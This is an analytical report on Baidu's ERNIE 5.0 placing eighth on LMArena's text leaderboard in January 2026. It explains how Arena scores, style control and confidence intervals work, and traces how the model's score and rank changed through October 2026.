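# ERNIE 5.0's LMArena results in January 2026 and how they compare with Western frontier models

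## What are ERNIE 5.0, LMArena and the models it was compared with?

ERNIE 5.0 is a large AI model from Baidu, a Chinese company best known for its search engine. It answers questions, writes prose and code, and takes in and produces images, audio and video. In January 2026, a version called ERNIE-5.0-0110 came eighth on the text leaderboard of LMArena, a public website where people vote for whichever of two AI answers they prefer, without knowing which models wrote them. No other Chinese model placed higher. The result led to comparisons with Western frontier models, the strongest public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

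### Baidu and ERNIE 5.0

Baidu was founded in 2000, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It runs a search engine, a cloud business and a driverless taxi service. Baidu (2026) reported 2025 revenue of 129.1 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion) and research and development costs of 20.4 billion yuan. ERNIE is its family of AI models, called Wenxin in China. Its ERNIE Assistant had 202 million monthly users in December 2025.

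Baidu unveiled ERNIE 5.0 at its annual Baidu World event on 13 November 2025 and opened a preview the same day (Baidu, 2025). The public could try it through the chatbot ERNIE Bot, and business customers through Qianfan, Baidu's cloud platform for AI models. LMArena added ERNIE-5.0-0110 to its text leaderboard on 14 January 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Baidu made ERNIE 5.0 generally available on 22 January, as Zheng reported in *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot* (2026).

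The digits 0110 look like a build date, 10 January. Earlier preview versions on LMArena fit this pattern, such as ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1203, which joined on 22 December. If so, the ranked build was about eleven weeks newer than ERNIE 5.0 Preview 1022, a text-oriented variant that VentureBeat described at the November launch. Baidu's results for investors also call the January release "an updated version of ERNIE 5.0". Reviews from November therefore concern an older build. One developer complained then that the model kept calling tools after being told not to, and Baidu acknowledged the bug and said it was working on a fix.

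Baidu says ERNIE 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The model has a mixture-of-experts design. It contains many small sub-networks, called "experts", and a component called a router picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token.

Less than 3% of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters are active at a time. That is under 72 billion, the ceiling given in *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The machines that run the model must still store all 2.4 trillion parameters, but the computation for each token is closer to that of a dense model more than thirty times smaller.

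ERNIE 5.0's parameter count of 2.4 trillion is not a good measure of its quality. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose the parameter counts of their recent closed models. Outside estimates run from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion, according to The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it*. Nobody outside those companies can therefore say how much bigger ERNIE 5.0 is, or whether it uses more parameters for each token.

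The more distinctive part of the design is how the model handles different media. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Baidu's ERNIE Team, 2026) describes training on text, images, video and audio together from the start. Many other systems start from a trained language model and attach separate components for pictures or sound, an approach known as late fusion. ERNIE 5.0 converts all four media into tokens, and the model learns to predict what comes next in the sequence. For text, it predicts the next token. For images, it predicts successively finer scales, and for video it also predicts the next frame. The router sends tokens from every medium to one shared pool of experts, without using a label for the medium.

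In the same training run, Baidu also optimised smaller versions cut from the full network. The ERNIE Team reports that a version with 53.7% of the active parameters and 35.8% of the total performed nearly as well as the full model. Baidu then fine-tuned the model on examples and used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Zheng adds that Baidu employed 835 specialists, in fields from finance and healthcare to literature and philosophy, who advised on qualities such as logical rigour and creativity.

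The January ranking tested only ERNIE 5.0's text abilities. LMArena keeps separate leaderboards for text, questions about images, image generation and video, and ERNIE-5.0-0110 entered the text one. According to the ERNIE Team, late fusion often forces a trade-off between handling several media and being good with language. A high place on a text leaderboard suggests that joint training did not weaken ERNIE 5.0's language ability much. This evidence is indirect, because a proper test would compare the model with a text-only version trained on the same budget.

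At the preview, Baidu charged developers $0.85 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens for API access to ERNIE 5.0. VentureBeat listed the equivalent prices as $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5.1, and $15 and $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. ERNIE 5.0's output price was about a third of GPT-5.1's, but the model cost more than seven times as much as Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo. A request could hold up to 128,000 tokens and a reply up to 64,000.

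Baidu did not publish ERNIE 5.0's weights, the parameter values others would need to run the model on their own machines, so outsiders can test only the version Baidu serves. The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* noted that this was a change of course, because Baidu had released the weights of earlier models. Two days before the November event, the company had released a much smaller model, ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, under a licence that allows commercial use. Outsiders also had little to read about ERNIE 5.0 at the time of the ranking, because its technical report is dated 4 February 2026, three weeks after the model joined the leaderboard.

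### LMArena and how a vote works

In LMArena's Battle mode, a user types a prompt and the site picks two models to answer it. It shows the two replies side by side without naming the models. The user can continue the conversation with both models or vote right away for either answer, a tie, or neither being good enough. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and picks a new pair for the next prompt.

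LMArena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. In January 2026 the site also had modes for comparing named models and for chatting with a single model, but neither affected the leaderboard. LMArena uses filters to remove votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity and from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. On 13 January 2026, the day before ERNIE-5.0-0110 appeared, the site finished an overhaul that applied such filters more consistently, but the rankings barely changed.

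LMArena estimates each model's Arena score from the remaining votes. The person who asked the question decides which reply is better without an answer key, and may not know whether either is correct. LMArena itself describes the leaderboard as a record of which models people prefer. Its voters are unpaid volunteers who bring their own questions, and the site estimates that around 70% of each month's prompts are new. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the exact questions than it is with a fixed test, but they can still learn what kind of answer voters like.

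LMArena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. A research group there called LMSYS built the site because it had no satisfactory way to compare its chatbot, Vicuna, with others, since a computer program cannot easily grade an answer to an open-ended question. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the site on 3 May 2023, about a week after it opened. The first leaderboard ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes. Vicuna came first, and ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model from Tsinghua University, came fifth.

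Chatbot Arena moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The project became a company in April 2025. Zhang's company profile, *LMArena*, names the founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive; Wei-Lin Chiang, the chief technology officer; and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who advises the company. LMArena raised $100 million that May. It raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, on 6 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined the leaderboard eight days later.

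LMArena changed its name to Arena on 28 January 2026. "LM" stood for "language model", but by then the site also compared systems that make images and video. Arena said it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

LMArena's revenue comes from the companies whose models it ranks. Zhang lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its main customers. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026. When the founders announced the company, LMArena promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider. LMArena still has a clear conflict of interest, though this doesn't prove that any particular ranking is wrong.

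### The comparison models

The nine models below are the most important comparisons for ERNIE 5.0. Eight are American, and the ninth, GLM-4.7, was the next best Chinese model in the January ranking.

| Model | Maker | Released | Joined LMArena's text leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | by spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | 2 October 2025 |
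| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 26 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 16 December 2025 (High), 18 December 2025 (standard) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | December 2025 | 17 December 2025 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI | December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |

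Seven of the nine models came out in the roughly nine weeks before ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined them. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which news reports of the January result named among the models ERNIE 5.0 had beaten. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at the top of the leaderboard in spring 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and by January 2026 Google had replaced it with Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was newer, but Anthropic had since released the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Beating either one is therefore weak evidence that Baidu had caught up with Google or Anthropic.

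The preview had the same timing problem. In its November launch slides, Baidu compared ERNIE 5.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of that summer. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 only hours before the event, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro five days after it.

Some names on the leaderboard, such as GPT-5.1 (High) and Grok 4.1 Thinking, include a label about how much the model reasons before it answers. Many recent models can first write out a long chain of working, in which they try approaches and check steps. This tends to help with hard problems, but it takes more time and costs more money. "High" is a setting for how much effort the model puts into reasoning. When LMArena added small versions of GPT-5 with that label in August 2025, it described them as running at the highest reasoning setting. Labels such as "xHigh" and "Max" appeared on the site later, so High is not always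 the highest setting.

"Thinking" in an entry's name usually means that the version reasons at length rather than answering more directly. Some names also include a reasoning limit, such as "thinking-32k" in one Claude Opus 4.5 entry, which allows about 32,000 tokens of reasoning. ERNIE-5.0-0110 has no such label, so its name doesn't show how much reasoning went into its answers.

LMArena scores and lists each setting of a model separately. It added Claude Opus 4.5 on 26 November as two entries, one labelled "thinking" and one not, and GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 also have two entries each. A single release can therefore take two places above a competitor.

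## Where did ERNIE 5.0 stand on the text leaderboard of 15 January 2026?

ERNIE-5.0-0110 was eighth on LMArena's text leaderboard of 15 January 2026, with an Arena score of 1,460. The seven entries above it were from Google, xAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (High) was directly below. This order comes from MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), slides in which the Japanese bank recorded the top ten of 16 January.

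| Rank | Entry | Company | Score (approximate, except ERNIE's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1,489 |
| 2 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | xAI | 1,477 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 1,471 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | Anthropic | 1,468 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | – |
| 6 | Grok 4.1 | xAI | 1,467 |
| 7 | Gemini 3 Flash (thinking-minimal) | Google | – |
| 8 | ERNIE-5.0-0110 | Baidu | 1,460 |
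| 9 | GPT-5.1 (High) | OpenAI | – |
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | – |

MUFG gives no scores. The Decoder reported ERNIE's score of 1,460 for 15 January. The other five scores come from AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026), an undated summary of the top five. It must describe a leaderboard from within a few weeks of the January ranking, because it includes Gemini 3 Flash, which LMArena added on 17 December, but not Claude Opus 4.6. LMArena added that model on 6 February, and it led MUFG's February list.

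It was probably not the board of 16 January, though, because AI Info Trend has Grok 4.1 in fifth place, where MUFG has Claude Opus 4.5. The article also contradicts itself by giving Google's Gemini 3 models the top three positions when its own list has Grok 4.1 Thinking second. Its scores are good enough for judging the rough size of the gaps, but not for settling a difference of one or two points.

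On those figures, ERNIE was about 29 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and about eight behind Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, which was fourth. The leader was 12 points ahead of the second entry, a larger gap than the one between fourth and eighth.

LMArena also publishes a vote count and a 95% interval for each score. The interval is a plus-or-minus range that reflects the limited number of votes. AI Info Trend reports more than 25,000 votes for Gemini 3 Pro. A trade site reported 4,813 votes and an interval of ±9 for ERNIE, but its article contains serious errors, described below.

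Readers can check these scores in the full leaderboard history, which Arena released as a public dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Each entry has a publication date. The dataset includes the text leaderboard both with and without style control (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers), so anyone looking up the January scores has to choose the matching version.

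### Comparing companies

The seven entries above ERNIE 5.0 belonged to four models: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last three each held two places, one for each reasoning setting. If each model counts once, at its best setting, ERNIE 5.0 was fifth. If each company counts once, Baidu was fourth, behind Google, xAI and Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI.

ERNIE 5.0, Baidu's flagship, ranked below every Gemini 3 entry. These included Google's top model, Gemini 3 Pro, and two entries for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. One Flash entry was five places above ERNIE. The other, in seventh place, was one place above ERNIE and used a setting that keeps reasoning short. LMArena labelled that entry "thinking-minimal", which MUFG's January list shortens to "Thinking". The Google model that ERNIE beat was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the previous generation.

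Both of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 entries ranked above ERNIE, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was two places below it. Claude Opus 4.1, which LMArena had listed since August 2025, was outside the top ten. Both versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 ranked ahead of ERNIE, in second and sixth place.

Every entry above ERNIE had joined the leaderboard in the previous two months, so Baidu had passed Google's and Anthropic's older models but not their newest.

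OpenAI is the exception, because ERNIE finished ahead of its newest models too. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.1 (High), was in ninth place. Baidu's fourth place among companies therefore depended on a very small lead over that model, and The Decoder described the two models as on a par.

GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5.1 but did worse with LMArena's voters. Neither its High nor its standard version made the overall top ten, although both had been on the board since mid-December. GPT-5.2 (High) did lead the math category in the same January ranking, with ERNIE second.

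GPT-5.2 (High) ranked 40th in MUFG's list of 8 April, but about half of the 39 entries above it had joined after mid-January. Without them, it would have ranked about 19th. This is only a rough estimate of its January rank, because scores change as people cast more votes.

GPT-5.2 (High) ranked second on LMArena's separate web development leaderboard, according to AI Info Trend, despite its weak overall text ranking. The text results therefore do not show that Baidu had overtaken OpenAI in general.

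OpenAI's low position in January was probably partly due to which versions of its models were on the board. On 21 February, LMArena's successor, Arena, added GPT-5.2 Chat, a version made for conversation in ChatGPT, and it took fifth place in MUFG's February list. The large difference between it and the version of GPT-5.2 listed in January may also reflect other improvements, since the Chat build was dated 10 February. But a model set to reason at length can be excellent at hard problems and still give everyday answers that voters like less.

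### Comparing Chinese models

ERNIE was the only Chinese model in the top ten. The Decoder names Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 as the next-best Chinese model but does not give its rank or score, so it was eleventh at best. GLM-4.7 was 39th in MUFG's April list, one place above GPT-5.2 (High), and the same adjustment for newer models would put it about 18th in January. If that is roughly right, ERNIE was about ten places ahead of the next Chinese model.

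"Next best Chinese model" probably means the next best from a company other than Baidu. LMArena had already listed several preview versions of ERNIE 5.0. In April, an entry called "Ernie 5.0 Preview" was nine places above GLM-4.7. If the order was the same in January, the second-best Chinese entry was also Baidu's.

ERNIE 5.0 faced solid competition from other Chinese models. By mid-January LMArena had tested models from most of the country's leading developers, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2.1. Baidu's timing was good, however, because some of these models were several months old and newer rivals had not yet joined the leaderboard. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 Thinking joined on 27 January and Zhipu's GLM-5 on 11 February.

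ERNIE was also not the first Chinese model to reach the top ten. MUFG's slides include two earlier lists, each with a single Chinese model near the bottom of the top ten. Yi Large Preview, from the start-up 01.AI, was ninth in June 2024, and DeepSeek V3 was tenth in April 2025. ERNIE's eighth place was slightly better than either, but two lists so far apart can't show whether another Chinese model ranked higher in between.

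### Dates and errors in the press coverage

LMArena added ERNIE-5.0-0110 on 14 January. The Decoder's figures are for 15 January, and MUFG's list is for 16 January. Arena's changelog records no other additions to the text leaderboard until 20 January, so the two sources cover essentially the same models. They also give ERNIE the same rank.

AI CERTs' *ERNIE-5.0 cracks global top-10 leaderboard* gives a different date, 12 January, which was two days before LMArena listed the model. The article has ERNIE's score and rank right, but the rest of its table is wrong. It puts GPT-5.2 (High) first with 1,534 points and a model called "Gemini Ultra" on 1,497. Neither GPT-5.2 nor any model called Gemini Ultra was in the top ten.

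The score of 1,534 is also implausible for the overall text leaderboard at that time. It is 45 points above the figure AI Info Trend gives for Gemini 3 Pro. Even after stronger models had arrived, Arena put the average of the top five at nearly 1,500 when it released its dataset. AI CERTs may have confused the overall ranking with the math category, where GPT-5.2 (High) was first. The error could also be AI-generated, since the article ends with a disclaimer that some of its content may be.

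The 4,813 votes and the ±9 interval also come from AI CERTs. For a model that wins about half of its contests, the 95% interval on LMArena's scale is roughly ±680 divided by the square root of the number of votes, ignoring ties and treating the opponents' scores as known. For 4,813 votes, this gives about ±10, so the two numbers are plausible together, but someone who invented the vote count could also have chosen an interval to match. Both figures are best treated as unconfirmed until someone checks them against Arena's dataset.

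The news site Decrypt made a different mistake when it called GPT-5.2 (High) unreleased. LMArena had listed the model for web development since 11 December and for text since 16 December. The error makes Baidu look better, because GPT-5.2 (High) was the only model ahead of ERNIE in math. A reader who believed it was unreleased would conclude that ERNIE was the best math model on the leaderboard that the public could use. In fact, ERNIE 5.0 had not yet had its general release.

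## What does a score of 1,460 mean, and did it hold?

An Arena score is meaningful only in comparison with other Arena scores. In January 2026, ERNIE-5.0-0110 scored 1,460, about 29 points below Gemini 3 Pro. At that gap, voters who pick a winner between the two models should choose Gemini about 54% of the time. ERNIE's score had fallen to 1,452 by late March and 1,446 by October. By March, GPT-5.1 (High) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were very slightly ahead of it.

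### How votes become scores

LMArena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that describes each competitor's strength with a single number. The chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Gemini 3 Pro scored 29 points higher than ERNIE, so its expected chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−29/400)), or about 54.2%. ERNIE should win about 46 of every 100 comparisons that have a winner.

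| Gap in points | Chance that the higher-scoring model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 29 | 54.2% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

When two models are this close, each point of score adds about 0.14 percentage points to the expected win rate, so a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. Someone who tried ERNIE and Gemini 3 Pro side by side on a dozen questions would not notice that gap. Clearly distinguishing a 54% win rate from an even split takes more than 500 votes between the two models.

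LMArena has hundreds of models, and many pairs seldom meet, so it estimates all the scores together instead of measuring each gap directly from the votes. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes the calculation as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. It starts with trial scores and uses them to calculate the chance of each result in the voting record. Each vote adds a penalty, which is larger the less likely the actual result was. If Gemini has a 54% chance of beating ERNIE, a win for Gemini adds a penalty of 0.61 and a win for ERNIE adds 0.78. The regression adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

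When results do not agree perfectly, the fit finds the scores that come closest to matching them. Suppose that A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A also beats C in 60 of 100. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time. The best compromise puts A 47 points above B, and B 47 points above C. With those scores, A should beat B about 57 times and C about 63 times, which adds up to the 120 wins that A actually had.

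Because the fit uses every vote at once, ERNIE's score can change after votes that didn't include ERNIE. If GPT-5.1 starts losing more often to Grok, for instance, ERNIE's earlier wins over GPT-5.1 count for less. The order of the votes makes no difference. The fit differs in both ways from Elo, the chess rating that many news reports mention when they describe LMArena. An Elo rating changes after each game and never settles on a final value.

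A score of 1,460 means nothing by itself, because LMArena could add 100 points to every score without changing any prediction. Multiplying the results by 400 and adding 1,000 puts them in the range of chess ratings, a step Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as "purely cosmetic".

Percentages of an Arena score are therefore also meaningless. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at 3.3% in March 2026. That appears to be a score of 1,503 divided by one of 1,455. The lead was 48 points, which means a win rate of about 57%. If LMArena added 2,000 to its scores instead of 1,000, the same lead would be about 2%.

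### What style control changes

The score of 1,460 is very probably style-controlled. Arena's text leaderboard still used style control by default in October 2026, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results. Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard in August 2025, switching the default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit because style had different effects on search answers.

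LMSYS (2024) introduced style control to separate the effect of an answer's style from that of its substance. It measures each answer's length and counts its headers, bold passages and lists. The regression includes the differences between the two answers on these measures, along with the gap between the models' scores. It estimates from the votes how much each difference helps an answer win, and it uses the same estimates for all models.

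Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 56% of the time. Without style control, that corresponds to a gap of 42 points. Suppose also that A usually writes longer answers, and that the extra length is worth an estimated 20 points, based on votes across the whole leaderboard. The style-controlled gap is then 22 points, which means A would win about 53% of the time if both models wrote answers of the same length.

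The 54% figure is Gemini 3 Pro's predicted share of votes against ERNIE when their answers are similar in length and formatting. Gemini's share of the actual votes may have been higher or lower, depending on which model wrote longer answers.

Style control only partly corrects for the effect of style on votes. It does not measure a friendly tone or flattery, so a model that gains votes that way keeps the benefit in its score. It can also correct too much, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful material, and a regression cannot completely separate that from padding.

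### How LMArena calculates the 95% interval

If LMArena had collected a different few thousand votes under the same conditions, ERNIE would have received a slightly different score. The 95% interval is an estimate of how large such differences are likely to be.

Until July 2025 LMArena estimated this by bootstrapping, which meant drawing new sets of votes at random from the real ones, calculating the scores for each set, and measuring how much they varied. It then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, under which the errors in an estimate like this follow a bell curve once there are enough votes. The width of the curve depends on how quickly the total penalty grows as a score moves away from its best value, and on how much individual votes vary. Arena reports that the two methods gave nearly identical intervals, but the formula needs far less computing.

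In the same update, LMArena started giving more weight to kinds of battles that appear less often, because new models have fewer votes than old ones. This stops the most frequently tested models from dominating the fit, but makes the intervals somewhat wider.

The rule of thumb of ±680 divided by the square root of the number of votes still works fairly well. It gives ±4.9 for 19,000 votes, and ERNIE's published interval with about that many was ±5. A model needs four times as many votes to halve its interval. For models with very many votes, the rule gives too narrow an interval, probably partly because of the weighting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 103,000 votes in March, which would give ±2, but its published interval was ±3.

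This agreement also indicates that the scale uses the Bradley–Terry formula with base 10. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the formula with the natural exponent *e* instead. Multiplying a coefficient from their version by 400 would make a 29-point gap equal to a win rate of only 52%, and the interval for 19,000 votes would be ±11 rather than the published ±5.

The calculations below use the unconfirmed ±9 from AI CERTs for ERNIE's January score. That width is realistic for a model with about 4,800 votes, since GPT-5.4 (High) had an interval of ±9 with 4,965 votes in March.

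### What "eighth" means

LMArena gives each model a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is simply its place when all the models are in order of score. The rank spread is the range of places that the model could have, given everyone's 95% intervals:

- **Best rank:** one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval.
- **Worst rank:** one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's interval.

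ERNIE's January score of 1,460 had an interval of ±9, so it could have been anything from 1,451 to 1,469. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead even allowing for that interval, and Grok 4.1 Thinking, at about 1,477, probably was too. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 1,471, but it wasn't clearly ahead because its own interval must have overlapped with ERNIE's. The highest rank ERNIE could have held was therefore probably third.

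Its worst rank was probably eleventh or lower. The other nine models in the top ten all had intervals that probably reached above 1,451. So did an earlier build of ERNIE, Preview-1203, which had scored 1,451 in December according to Pandaily's *Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025). (The headline is wrong, since Gemini 3 Pro was already on the leaderboard with a score far above 1,451.)

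LMArena used to publish only each model's best possible rank. It stopped because this favoured models with wide confidence intervals, which are usually new ones. The first preview of ERNIE 5.0, Preview-1022, benefited from the old method. In November 2025 AIgazine reported that it was tied for second in the world, with a score of 1,432 ±13 from 2,132 votes. That rank meant only that no more than one model was clearly better.

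ERNIE's eighth place in January must be a raw rank, since the old method would probably have put it third. The change from second place to eighth is therefore not evidence of a fall, because the two ranks aren't comparable. The January version scored 28 points higher than the November preview, but it faced stronger opponents and LMArena was reporting a less generous kind of rank.

### Was ERNIE ahead of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro?

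The Decoder described ERNIE as on a par with GPT-5.1 (High) and ahead of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test this, we need the uncertainty in the gap between two scores, which is larger than the uncertainty in either score. The usual method is to square the two intervals, add them and take the square root. Intervals of ±9 and ±4 give ±9.8. Simply adding 9 and 4 would give ±13, which is too cautious because the two scores are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions.

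The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and ERNIE easily passes this test. Gemini had more than 25,000 votes, which suggests an interval of about ±4, so the 29-point gap has a margin of about ±10. Gemini's true win rate against ERNIE was probably between 53% and 56%. But ERNIE's eight-point deficit to Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking could easily have been due to chance.

The reports of the January ranking do not give scores for the three models in The Decoder's comparison, but all three already had many votes, so their March scores are reasonable substitutes. By those scores, ERNIE's January lead was about five points over GPT-5.1 (High), seven over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each lead has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so only the lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was too large to attribute to chance.

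By late March even that lead was in doubt. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from that month, lists ERNIE in 25th place with a score of 1,452 ±5.

| Entry in late March 2026 | Score | Compared with ERNIE | Margin for the gap | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,486 ±4 | 34 higher | ±6 | No |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 1,455 ±4 | 3 higher | ±6 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,453 ±3 | 1 higher | ±6 | Yes |
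| ERNIE 5.0 preview | 1,450 ±7 | 2 lower | ±9 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,448 ±3 | 4 lower | ±6 | Yes |

"On a par" was therefore a good description of ERNIE and GPT-5.1 (High), and it would have been right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 too. With more votes, it also fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was only one point behind ERNIE by October. These results show only that LMArena's voters had no clear preference between the models, not that the models were exactly equal.

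CodeSOTA's row for the preview leaves out the build number, but the score and the strong showing suggest that it was Preview-1203. In January the new build seemed to be about nine points better than that preview. By March the difference was two points, so there was no longer good evidence that voters preferred the January build to the December one.

ERNIE's rank spread in March was also wide. Fourteen models had intervals entirely above ERNIE's, so its best rank was 15th. All 29 other models in CodeSOTA's list of 30 had intervals extending above the bottom of ERNIE's, so its worst rank was 30th or lower. Many models in this part of the leaderboard have nearly the same score, so a change of three or four points can move a model several places.

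### The score from January to October

| Leaderboard date | ERNIE-5.0-0110's score | 95% interval | Votes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | 1,460 | ±9 (unconfirmed) | 4,813 (unconfirmed) | The Decoder; interval and votes from AI CERTs |
| 19–31 March 2026 | 1,452 | ±5 | about 19,000 | CodeSOTA |
| about 22 October 2026 | 1,446 | ±4 | 36,487 | DataLearner |

CodeSOTA dates its copy only to March, but the models listed suggest it was made between 19 and 31 March. It includes Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, which Arena added on 19 March, but not the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, which Arena added on 31 March. That version would almost certainly have made the top 30, since two other versions of Grok 4.20 were in the top ten.

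Two other sources support CodeSOTA's figures. BestHub's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* lists the same scores for the top four models, with vote counts that match after rounding. For example, BestHub lists 11,801 votes for the top model and CodeSOTA lists 12,000. Stanford HAI's March scores for the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI are all within four points of CodeSOTA's. Its score for Alibaba's best model is 15 points lower, probably because Stanford collected its data before Qwen3.5-Max-Preview joined the leaderboard.

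The October figures come from DataLearner, a website that keeps its own copy of the leaderboard. The top rows of that copy match those LLM Reference took directly from Arena's dataset for 22 October. This is good evidence that DataLearner copied the right leaderboard, but it doesn't directly confirm ERNIE's row.

Anyone can make that check in Arena's public dataset by looking up ernie-5.0-0110 in the overall category of the style-controlled text leaderboard. Recalculating the score from the votes is harder. LMArena has published its leaderboard code as a package called Arena-Rank, but Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that it releases only a fraction of the voting data. The set of about 140,000 votes in LMArena's own example dates from July 2025, before ERNIE 5.0 existed, so outsiders can use it to test the method but not to reproduce ERNIE's score.

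### Why did the score fall?

The October score of 1,446 is five points below the bottom of the January interval. This can happen even if LMArena calculated the interval correctly, because about one in 20 intervals will miss the true value by chance. More importantly, the interval covers only the random error from collecting a limited number of votes, not later changes in the questions, the voters, the competing models or the way LMArena processes its data.

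Luck could explain most of the first drop, from 1,460 to 1,452. The March score includes the January votes, so the two scores should be closer together than independent scores would be. We therefore subtract the squares of the intervals instead of adding them. For ±9 and ±5, the expected movement is up to √(9² − 5²), or about 7.5 points in either direction. The eight-point fall is just outside that range.

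If the first 4,813 votes gave ERNIE a score of 1,460 and all 19,000 gave 1,452, the roughly 14,000 later votes alone correspond to a score of about 1,449. This estimate is rough because it ignores the weighting of votes, but it suggests that the first batch was unusually favourable to ERNIE.

We should expect some decline in any score that makes the news. Journalists wrote about ERNIE because it had entered the top ten. Among many new models with uncertain scores, those that start surprisingly high have had good luck more often than bad, so their scores tend to fall later. Preview-1022 followed this pattern, dropping from 1,432 in November 2025 to 1,418 by October 2026. Preview-1203's score seems to have held, at 1,451 in December and about 1,450 in March.

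The first votes may also have been cast under different conditions. ERNIE had 4,813 votes after only a day on the leaderboard, but between mid-January and late March it gained about 200 a day. At that rate, 4,813 votes would have taken more than three weeks to collect. If the count is right, most of them came from anonymous testing before LMArena listed the model. Because such scores can change, LMArena has since September 2025 marked the score of a model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its public release.

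#### A drift in all the scores

Since only the gaps between scores matter, the whole leaderboard can drift up or down without any change in the models' relative strength. That does not seem to have happened between January and March. Of the five January scores that AI Info Trend lists, two had risen by March and three had fallen:

| Model | January | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,489 | 1,486 | −3 |
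| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 1,477 | 1,472 | −5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,471 | 1,475 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 1,468 | 1,474 | +6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,467 | 1,461 | −6 |

Scores fell by less than one point on average, while ERNIE's fell by eight. AI Info Trend's figures are approximate, but they would have to be badly wrong for the other models to have fallen by eight points too.

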